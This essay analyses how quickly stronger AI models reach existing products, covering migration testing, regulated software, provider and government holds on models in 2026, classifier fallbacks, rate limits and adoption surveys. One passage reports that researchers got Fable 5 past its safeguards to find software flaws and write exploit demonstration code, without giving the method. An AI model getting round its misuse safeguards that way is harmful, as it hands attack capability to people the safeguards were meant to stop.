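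A migration can also go smoothly. Verint's question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for call-centre staff, and ran on Claude 3 Haiku until that model neared retirement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes how the company chose a replacement. It rejected two open-weight OpenAI models early because they could not reliably produce the required format. Qwen3-32B had the same fault until engineers added a few examples to the prompt. It then beat the old model on accuracy, speed and price, and Verint made it the main replacement. Apart from those examples, the old prompt worked well on the new models.

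The code usually needs little work. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) analysed 3,931 changes that open-source developers made to replace retired models. The median change added 6 lines when the product only sent prompts, 63 when the model used tools and 693 when the developer had trained a custom version of the old model. Products with custom versions are the hardest to move because the training does not carry over.

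### Medical software and other regulated uses

A firm in a regulated field may also have to satisfy a regulator. In the United States, a medical device can consist entirely of software, and its maker generally needs new clearance or approval before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Even when a change needs no new application, the maker has to assess it against that standard and record its reasoning and tests. Since late 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a plan for specified future changes, which the maker can then make without a new application.

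Such a plan suits a company that retrains its own model on new scans better than one that rents a general-purpose model, because the second company cannot describe in advance how its provider's next model will behave. It could perhaps commit to tests that any replacement must pass, but the FDA would have to accept those tests as sufficient.

*Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, Microsoft, 2026) advises firms to upgrade high-risk and regulated products manually and to certify each new version explicitly. The AI Wire notes that these migrations can stall during validation when people have to review the results. Certifying a model is also harder than certifying ordinary software because the same test can give different results on different days. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen et al., 2026) therefore treats one successful run as weak evidence and recommends continuing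 to test after release.

Pinning a version only postpones this work for the maker of a medical product. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to Kim. If the review takes longer than the notice period, the maker has to start it before Anthropic announces the retirement or temporarily disable the feature.

### Whether AI makes migration cheaper

Stronger models might remove much of this work. They may follow instructions well enough that integrations need fewer changes, and an AI agent could rewrite the prompts, run the tests and fix what fails. If so, the delay would shrink with each generation of models, which would count against the friction argument's premise that better models don't remove the obstacles to using them.

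Some evidence suggests that stronger models need less guidance. In tests by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini almost always met 44.7% of the requirements that the prompt left unstated, a larger share than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did. Updates were also more likely to improve results on stated requirements. But progress has not been steady. GPT-4.1 guessed less than its predecessor, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed exact formats less well than GPT-5.5.

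The evidence on automatic prompt rewriting is weaker. Verint tried an optimiser from Amazon and another called MIPROv2, and neither produced a prompt clearly better than the original. One rewritten prompt did well on the company's own questions, partly because the model more often declined to answer, but it did no better on a public test. Yang and colleagues got an average gain of 4.8% from optimisers that received feedback on each requirement, whereas standard ones helped little. Automatic rewriting can also cause regressions, so *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) recommends counting the cases a rewrite breaks as well as those it fixes.

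AI can run tests quickly, but it can also misjudge the results. Casey and colleagues compared several automatic measures with human graders. On Verint's own questions, they estimated that the best measure accepted about 37.5% of wrong answers, though this is based on only 14 such answers. The judging model will also need replacing at some point, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that its replacement may grade differently. A firm that replaced the judge and the product's model together could not easily tell which had caused a change in the scores.

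These experiments probably understate what AI can do now. Verint's judge was Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and prompt optimisers are much simpler than agents that can inspect a whole product and work on it for hours. AI already does part of the job, since 43% of the changes in Kim's full sample carried a tag naming an AI coding assistant as co-author. Kim draws no conclusion from this, and a tag does not show how much time the assistant saved.

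The savings should be largest where a program can check the answer. An agent could run Tursio's questions, compare the resulting database queries with the correct ones and rewrite the prompts until every query passes, perhaps overnight. Tripathi and colleagues planned to add AI rewriting to their method but had not yet tried it. The savings should be smaller where people disagree about what a good answer is, as at Verint, where the three graders sometimes judged the same reply differently and had to agree on rules as they went along. An agent could apply those rules, but the company still had to decide what counted as a good reply.

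### The delay for different firms

Testing and repair add a couple of weeks for a careful firm that already has a good set of tests, and a couple of months for one that has to build them. The wait before this work starts can be much longer. Verint has to migrate roughly once every 12 months, when a provider withdraws a model. A firm that migrates only then would start about six months after a capability jump, on average. It could start sooner, but every migration takes engineers away from other work, and Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models. A medical product may need months more for review, although this is a rough judgement and the time will vary greatly with the risk.

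A careless firm that spends almost no time on testing may still get the new model later than a careful one. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations from retired models came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after it, and only 4.5% of developers' notes on their changes mentioned a set of tests. In one product that identified dog breeds, an error handler hid the failure and labelled every dog a golden retriever. Kim's sample consists of open-source projects, many of which may have few users, but popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. Nearly half of the late migrations showed no sign that anything had broken. Longer notice seemed to help. When OpenAI gave a year's warning before closing one of its services, only 13% of migrations were late.

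A firm on automatic upgrades gets the new model without waiting for tests. On Azure's fastest setting, the upgrade arrives within two weeks of a new default. The firm gets the new abilities and the regressions together. Tursio makes repairs before it switches models, but a firm on automatic upgrades can make them only after customers complain or somebody checks the results. If the damage is serious, the firm can go back to the old version while it is still available and then begin the weeks of testing.

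## How developers and governments hold new models back

A firm cannot test or install a new model until the provider gives it access, even if it has already written its tests and shortened its prompt for that model. Every request goes through an endpoint, and the company that runs it can check who sent the request, what it asks for and how much the sender has already used. The company can then refuse requests from certain customers, on certain topics or above a set rate.

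Migration takes time even if everybody wants to move quickly. But when a provider or government holds a model back, it has chosen the delay and can end it in a day.

### Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

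These organisations could use Mythos Preview through the ordinary Claude API and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other customers already used the same services for older Claude models, but they did not have Anthropic's permission to use Mythos Preview.

Two weeks later, OpenAI held GPT-5.5 back from its API for only a day. It released the model in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, on April 23, and opened the API the next day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) attributes the gap to the different safeguards that API use requires. The safeguards likely differ because OpenAI runs all of ChatGPT, whereas API requests come from other companies' products, whose users OpenAI may know little about. The delay hardly matters to a shop, but it gave OpenAI's own products a one-day lead over outside competitors.

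Anthropic's hold ended after nine weeks, on June 9, when it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for its approved partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the model from answering. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams, so the length of the hold depended partly on how many people it assigned to them.

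### The export controls of June

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after three days on sale because of a US government order. The order, which Anthropic received on June 12, required it to cut off every foreign national's access to both new models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

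Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the legal basis was the Commerce Department's power to control exports for national security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls in this way.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic argued that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a commercial product. The government did not detail its concern in its letter, so the public account of the bypass comes largely from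 Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a 19-day suspension, first on Anthropic's own platforms and later on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The order did not affect older models, so developers who had moved to Fable 5 could switch back to Claude Opus 4.8 by changing the model name in their requests. Few products can have depended on abilities unique to Fable 5 after three days of use, so the suspension did less damage than it would have after a year.

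### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. This was the first time American officials had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got access on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

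OpenAI complied but objected, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the model, and OpenAI released it to everyone on July 9, after a 13-day hold. GPT-5.6 entered Microsoft's and GitHub's products the same day.

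Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it did, but a White House official answered that "no such permission is required or granted". The law supports the official's position. As Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* explains, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 forbids mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models and sets up a voluntary framework instead. But OpenAI had just seen the same government force a rival's newest models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

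The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. If a model scores above a certain threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government up to 30 days with it before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that officials may be able to widen or narrow the review without telling the public. The voluntary review has a time limit, whereas the export order against Fable 5 took effect immediately and had no announced end.

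### Gemini 4 Argon

In July, Google limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that finds and repairs software flaws, to governments and trusted partners (Paganini, 2026, *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*). On September 30, it released its most powerful general model, Gemini 4 Argon, first to members of the Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the program as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security firms.

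Argon also does long legal and financial tasks, so a law firm had to wait because hackers might misuse the same model. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* notes that Fairwind members may not resell or share their access, so the firm could not get Argon through another company's product either. Paid API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were next in line. Google announced no date for them and said it would first use the early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*.

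| Model | Hold began | General access | Delay | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | June 9, as Fable 5 | 63 days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (API only) | April 23 | April 24 | 1 day | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 12 | July 1 | 19 days | US government |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | No date at the announcement | Open | Google |

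The table measures delays from public announcements, which makes them look a little shorter than they were. Many of Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks by April 7, and nearly 200 early partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release.

### When a weaker model answers

Anthropic did not give every user Fable 5's full capabilities at release. When the model's classifiers flag a request about hacking, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. The same happens when a customer seems to be collecting answers in bulk to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. At launch, Anthropic reported that these switches to Opus 4.8 affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

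That average is a poor guide to any particular product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Opus 4.8 succeeds at 60% of a product's tasks and Fable 5 at 80%. If f is the share of requests that fall back to Opus, moving from Opus to Fable raises the success rate by (1 − f) × 20 points. A general coding assistant with 5% of its requests flagged gains 19 points, a security scanner with 70% flagged gains 6, and a biology tool with 95% flagged gains 1. The shop gains the full 20, because its customers ask about parcels and the classifiers don't flag their requests. The formula assumes that the new model's advantage is the same on every request. In hacking the advantage was probably larger than average, so the security scanner would lose more to the fallback than the formula predicts.

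Anthropic's classifiers block ambiguous requests, such as a search for security vulnerabilities, and deliberately block some that are probably harmless. A programming team using a single code review feature may therefore get Fable 5's assessment of a faulty calculation and the older model's assessment of a security hole in the next file. The classifier that Anthropic added after the export controls flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, so the original 5% figure is probably too low for coding products since July.

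In products that use the API, a blocked request goes to the older model only if the developer has arranged it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request returns a normal, successful response with a marker for the refusal and, if the block came before the model had written anything, no text. A product that does not check for the marker could show its user an empty reply. For most models, a single setting makes the API retry with a model that Anthropic recommends. After one fallback, later messages in that conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so one suspicious question may leave the user with that model for the rest of the task.

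Some blocks are unrelated to dangerous topics. Developers used to improve older models' answers by telling them to write out their reasoning in a separate section first. A prompt like this can now trigger a block because the classifiers treat it as an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic recommends no fallback model in this case, so the developer has to rewrite a prompt that worked on older models.

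Anthropic also keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days to investigate misuse. Firms that have promised their customers not to store data must resolve this conflict before they switch to these models, and GitHub left Fable 5 off by default for a similar reason. A safety measure at the API endpoint can therefore slow deployment by the firms that use the API.

Later releases narrowed the restrictions somewhat. Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, which falls back to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic kept the basic division in the next version, opening Fable 5.1 to all customers, with classifiers for the same categories, and reserving Mythos 5.1 for approved ones.

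### Too few chips

A developer may want to give everyone access to a model but lack the computing capacity to do so. It then has to choose whose access to restrict, for instance with a waiting list or with rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens a customer may use each minute.

Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 at launch and gave businesses that pay per token priority over subscribers. API customers had full access from the first day. Subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly fee, were to have the model for two weeks. From June 23, they would have to buy credits to use it until Anthropic had more capacity. The export controls interrupted this plan. When Fable 5 came back on July 1, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it, but only until July 7.

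Anthropic eased the restriction on July 20, when the Max and Team Premium plans began to include Fable 5 permanently, still at half of their limits. People on cheaper plans had to keep buying credits to use it. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning that few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. He also wonders whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free the capacity.

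This shortage caused little delay for existing integrations, because most of them use the API. Rate limits can matter more, and they affect heavy users first. Under a hypothetical limit of 100 requests a minute, the shop with 10,000 questions a day would stay well within the limit, since it averages about seven a minute. A software firm with 50 agents that each send ten requests a minute would need five times the limit, though its agents may be able to do the most with the new model.

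Limited computing capacity can also restrict access to one version of a model. OpenAI planned to run GPT-5.6 Sol on very fast Cerebras chips starting in July, but only for selected customers until it had more of the chips. Everyone else could use the same model at ordinary speed.

### How long a hold can last

A developer can keep an ability scarce only until another developer offers it. Anthropic's team expected competing laboratories to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly*. On June 26, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit software flaws. Sol used about a third as many output tokens as Mythos Preview.

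The two models may not have been equal in practice. In OpenAI's tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the components of an attack, but it did not build a complete attack on its own. Mythos Preview had combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. The targets differ, so this comparison is loose too. Even so, a lead that Anthropic had expected to last at least six months had shrunk a great deal in under three.

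Competition has weakened some limits much faster than others. It helped end the rationing of Fable 5 within weeks, because subscribers could switch to OpenAI. Security researchers frustrated by Fable 5's refusals have fewer alternatives. OpenAI's classifiers can pause an answer from GPT-5.6 while a larger model reviews the conversation, and Google designed Argon to refuse requests that could help a cyberattack. As long as the leading developers all keep such safeguards, they compete mainly to block fewer harmless requests by mistake.

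Open-weight models are harder to contain. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer has published them, anyone with suitable hardware can host a copy and decide who may use it and whether to run classifiers. Neither the developer nor a government can switch off copies that others have already downloaded.

The abilities at issue in the dispute over Fable 5 remained available during the 19 days it was offline. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that found the flaws in the Amazon report and wrote the same demonstration. Because the flaws were simple, this result does not show that Kimi K2.7 could do the more advanced hacking for which Anthropic had restricted Mythos.

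Nagle and Yue estimate that open models take three to six months to catch up with closed ones on benchmarks, which gives a rough idea of how long a closed developer's restriction can work against a determined user. The gap may be longer for hacking than for general tests. Anthropic tries to lengthen the gap by blocking distillation, so that competitors can't train their models on Fable 5's answers.

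These holds may need to last only a few months to achieve their purpose. Anthropic wrote in April that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to safety, and it wanted the defenders of important software to start first. If a bank repairs a flaw in May, an attacker who gets a capable model in August can no longer exploit that flaw. The benefit depends on how quickly organisations install the repairs, and installing them may take longer than finding the flaws.

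These delays are short compared with those in the friction argument. The public waited 85 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview until Fable 5 returned for good, about 0.5% of the 45 years that electric motors needed to take over American factories. A full government review would add 30 days for each covered model.

Learning and reorganisation spread out the impact of a capability jump because each firm moves at its own pace, whereas a hold keeps most customers waiting and then admits them on the same day. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Without the hold, developers could have had most of the improvement in April and the rest in June. Instead they received both parts at once, so the hold delayed the jump and, if anything, made it steeper for them.

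Unlike the other delays, the delay on restricted abilities has no fixed end. In October, six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who still had to apply and qualify. Society has kept comparable limits on explosives and prescription drugs for generations. Limits on AI models could last that long only if every developer of a comparable model kept them. A single open-weight release at that level would end the limits for anyone with the hardware to run the model.

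## Whether fast model replacement defeats the friction argument

The delays from testing, cost and restricted releases are too short to carry the friction argument. Someone who thinks fast model replacement defeats it could reason like this:

1. Many organisations already have products and working habits built around an AI model.
2. A better model can take the old one's place within weeks.
3. Much of what the better model can do fits those products as they are.
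4. People use the new abilities once they have them.
5. That use changes outcomes, such as how much work gets done, how well and by whom.
6. So a large part of a capability jump's impact arrives soon after the jump.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If every product had a new model by tomorrow but nobody asked it for anything new, very little would change.

Hardly anyone disputes that models can be replaced quickly. OpenAI started moving ChatGPT's paying users to GPT-6 on October 7, 2026 and its free users a day later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Free users got GPT-6 Luna and most paying users got GPT-6 Sol. Few people got the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, because it was available only through the Pro setting. How much of a jump in capability existing products can use is less clear, since nobody has measured the reachable share, s. There is more evidence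 on how many organisations have a model to replace, whether people use the new model's added capabilities, and whether their work changes as a result.

### How many firms have a model to replace

The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses about AI every two weeks, and in November 2025 it added a longer set of questions for about three months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers. Between November and January, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Of these, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. The most common uses were in sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and IT (41%), and the least common were in distribution, production and purchasing. The shop with the support tool, which uses AI to answer customers but not in its warehouse, would be a typical adopter.

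By December 2026 the share of firms using AI had reached 25.0%, according to Goldman Sachs's reading of the same survey, reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That was 2.3 points more than firms had predicted six months earlier, and 28.2% expected to use AI within the next six months. Most of the rise seems to be recent, because the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% for December 2025 to early May. In the year before the bureau changed its question in November 2025, the share rose by only 3.9 points, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Adoption has probably sped up, although the two growth rates aren't strictly comparable, because the old question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services" and the new one covers any business function.

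Even so, three quarters of American workplaces report no use of AI, and replacing one model with another doesn't give them new capabilities. Other surveys give a very different impression.

| What the survey counts | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in at least one function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
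| People who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers employed at a firm that has adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Workplaces that use AI | December 2026 | 25% |

The 41% and 78% come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), which attributes the gaps mainly to differences in who answers each survey and what it counts. John Haltiwanger, an economist who worked with Bonney, explains the effect of firm size in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). About 90% of American firms have fewer than 20 employees, but they account for only about 20% of employment. Suppose nine firms have five employees each and a tenth has 180. If only the tenth uses AI, 10% of the firms have adopted it, but 80% of the workers are at a firm that has.

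The weighted figures support the objection better, and there is some reason to use them, since replacing a model at a large firm affects many people at once. But they include a firm's warehouse packers as soon as someone in marketing uses a chatbot. None of the surveys separates API integrations from employees using a chatbot in a browser. Both can get a new model overnight, but only the integration is likely to have access to the firm's payment system.

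The Census figures also may not be representative. Bonney and colleagues had answers from about 117,000 businesses, only around 10% of those the bureau asked, and firms that answer government surveys may not be typical. If the figures are roughly right, the first premise looks sound for very large firms in information, finance and professional services, where 50% to 60% used AI a year ago. It is weak for restaurants, hotels, transport and most small shops.

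### "Deployment is not diffusion"

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that deployment is now instantaneous. In AI as Normal Technology, they answer claims of rapid adoption by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". How far a capability has spread depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Their most striking example is "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after these models arrived in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are keen early adopters themselves, found the number hard to grasp.

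They also give little weight to a popular chart on which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix did. They think the chart mostly reflects curious people trying a much-discussed app, and that two months is too short for users to rebuild their work around it. They add that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. This last point is now weaker than the others, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

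Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI adoption feels faster than earlier waves of technology, and they no longer attribute this mainly to a cognitive bias. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer. Prices fell slowly, and many people practised at work or at a friend's house, so by the time they bought a connection they had some idea what to do with it. With AI, people already have access when they hear of a use for it, so they have to decide right away whether to try it, and the vast majority of the time they decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that removing the wait for access has made diffusion "slightly faster" but has made it feel dramatically faster.

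This is a strong reply to anyone who counts users with access as users affected. It fits model replacement less well, because it concerns people who are deciding whether to start. A closer comparison would be a household whose dial-up internet is replaced overnight with broadband. Pages load faster that day without anyone learning anything new, but watching films online takes longer to catch on because somebody has to discover that it is now possible. A new model in an old product probably works the same way. On the first day, the shop's customers get better answers to the questions they already ask, while the letters of complaint to the courier come later, if at all.

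### GPT-5's automatic router

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, was close to an experiment on this point. Until then, people who wanted a thinking model had to select it from a menu. *Introducing GPT-5* announced a router that chose for them, so they no longer had to know that a thinking model existed.

Three days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the effect on daily use, which Willison (2025) quotes.

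| ChatGPT users | Used a reasoning model on a given day, before GPT-5 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Less than 1% | 7% |
| Plus (paying) | 7% | 24% |

The figure that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for all users matches the one for free users, and the figure for Plus users was already seven times as high. This makes little difference to their point if most users don't pay. The speed of the change matters more. Use among free users rose at least sevenfold in three days, without users having to take a course or read a guide.

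The router may not have caused all of the increase. Plus subscribers could still choose the thinking version manually, and a well-publicised launch leads people to try new features. Altman also raised the limits on reasoning the same weekend, but too late to explain much of the increase. For free users, who had mostly ignored the old option, the router is the most likely cause.

Many users hated the launch, and complaints quickly filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum. One post with 10,000 upvotes called the release a bait-and-switch. Platformer describes users whose workflows had broken, others who suspected the router was sending them to cheaper models, and others who missed the personality of GPT-4o, the former default, as they would miss a friend. The journalist Sharon Goldman writes in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025) that developers complained of worse performance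 and that OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing.

The anger was mainly about losing GPT-4o, however, rather than about automatic reasoning. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) identified this loss as the biggest complaint, because OpenAI had withdrawn its older models without notice on the day GPT-5 arrived. Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back and conceded that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake. Within a week, users could bypass the router with "Fast" and "Thinking" settings, according to iAfrica. GPT-4o then stayed in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026, so the protest kept it available for about six more months.

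On December 11, 2025, after four months, OpenAI removed the router for free users, making the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default and leaving reasoning as a menu option. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says OpenAI made the change because reasoning models cost more per answer and could take minutes to respond, which led some people to come back less often.

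Both sides can cite the router, but on the fourth premise it supports the objection, because use can spread in days where a provider can make the choice for its users. Narayanan and Kapoor counted GPT-5 as support for their view when the router was still new, because it showed a developer turning from raw capability to the patient work of building products. But that work multiplied the use of a capability within three days. They also used the thinking models as an example of how slowly people take up new abilities, but much of what that example measured was users not opening a menu.

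The December reversal supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI had removed one obstacle to use, but users' impatience and its own costs remained. Even at the peak, 93% of free users didn't use a reasoning model on a given day. Some of them would have benefited from one, but many were presumably asking for a recipe or a birthday message, where a minute of thought adds nothing. So neither the 1% nor the 7% measures how far use fell short of what would have been worthwhile.

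Some of the remaining obstacles may also be technical, and better models can remove the technical ones. In January 2026 OpenAI cut the time its model spent thinking at the standard setting, again because users preferred speed. By October, GPT-6 could start an answer while it was still reasoning, which gave users something to read while they waited. But OpenAI still hasn't gone back to choosing for everyone. With GPT-5.6, it gave free users a "Think" button for harder questions, according to *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*.

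### People with the same job who use AI differently

ChatGPT's figures include use outside work, so a survey by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, is a better source for use at work. They surveyed about 5,000 Americans in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in the worker's occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which ones generative AI helped with.

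They call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but only one occupation in six exceeded 70%, and no task did. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers who could have used AI did so, although others doing the same work had found a use for it.

Use also depended on more than what the technology could do. Several published scores that predict which occupations AI will affect explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in actual use. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or modest technical skills. People in jobs with a lot of freedom in how they work used it more than predicted. If Bick and colleagues are right about the reasons, many of the obstacles are outside the model, which is consistent with the friction argument.

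One of their findings fits the friction argument less well. People who had used generative AI for longer used it for more tasks, and workers whose jobs included one task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues suspect that learning to use AI takes an initial effort that then helps with many tasks, though a survey can't rule out that some people just like new tools. If this explanation is right, existing users have already made that effort when a new model arrives, and they should find its new abilities sooner than beginners would. People who never started using AI get nothing from the replacement. A jump in capability would then widen the gap between users and non-users within an occupation before it changed the occupation as a whole.

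### Whether use changes outcomes

The last premise is the hardest to test, and most of the available figures concern jobs. In the Census data that Bonney and colleagues analysed, 66% of the firms using AI said it only helped people with tasks they already did, and 2% had cut jobs because of it. Those answers date from last winter, before the latest agents. A newer OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries found much the same, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Of the firms that used AI, 11% had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms that didn't use it. Only a third of the AI users that had cut staff said AI played any role, and most of those called the role minor.

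Layoff announcements don't track model releases either. Lichtenberg reports that American employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra all came out in between. If better models quickly displaced workers, one might expect the number to have risen. But these figures are poor evidence, because a company's stated reason for a layoff is partly public relations, and the figures leave out firms that quietly stop hiring.

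Customer service is the exception that best supports the objection. Employment in American call centres is 39% below its trend, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis cited by Infobae. Offshoring and older kinds of automation may explain part of that. But a support tool like the shop's does a call-centre worker's job almost from start to finish, so when a new model resolves more questions without help, fewer reach a human the same week. Across occupations in general, the same analysis found only a weak effect, with ten percentage points more exposure to AI associated with about 0.1 points less employment growth a year.

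Organisational change may help explain the difference. Haltiwanger told the Richmond Fed that few firms in the Census survey reported that AI had reduced employment, but those that did tended to be making large organisational changes. Bonney and colleagues found a similar pattern in their statistical analysis. Employment fell in firms that had built AI into their business functions and invested in it, while workers' own use of AI for writing or searching showed no such link once the analysis accounted for that integration and investment. This pattern roughly matches the history of electric factories, but it doesn't prove that reorganisation caused the job losses, since a firm in trouble may cut staff and buy AI at the same time.

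Jobs are only one outcome, and a firm could get far more done with the same people. Bonney and colleagues found that firms which used AI more broadly performed better, although successful firms may simply have more money to spend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor raise another doubt about such gains, arguing that competition in law and scientific research turns higher productivity into an arms race. If AI lets the lawyers on both sides write twice as many motions, each law firm is more productive, but the court takes longer to reach a judgment.

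### An illustrative formula

The dispute is partly about quantities, and a simple formula shows which ones matter. Let I(t) be the fraction of a capability jump's potential impact that the world has realised by time t after release. Existing integrations can deliver the share s, and the remaining 1 − s has to wait for new products or rebuilt ones. Let m(t) be the fraction realised so far within existing integrations and d(t) the fraction realised within new ones. Then

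I(t) = s·m(t) + (1 − s)·d(t)

In an invented example, existing integrations realise 0.6 of their part of the impact after one month and 0.9 after a year, while new integrations realise 0.01 after one month and 0.10 after a year. With s = 0.15, the impact after one month is 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.01, or about 0.10.

| Reachable share s | Impact after one month | Impact after one year |
|---|---|---|
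| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

The row for zero shows the friction argument in its purest form, where no existing integration can deliver anything. With a reachable share of just s = 0.15, the first month brings ten times as much impact as in the zero row, and almost half of the first year's total. Yet 78% of the potential is still unrealised after a year, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that most of the impact was gradual, though they could not say this with s = 0.6.

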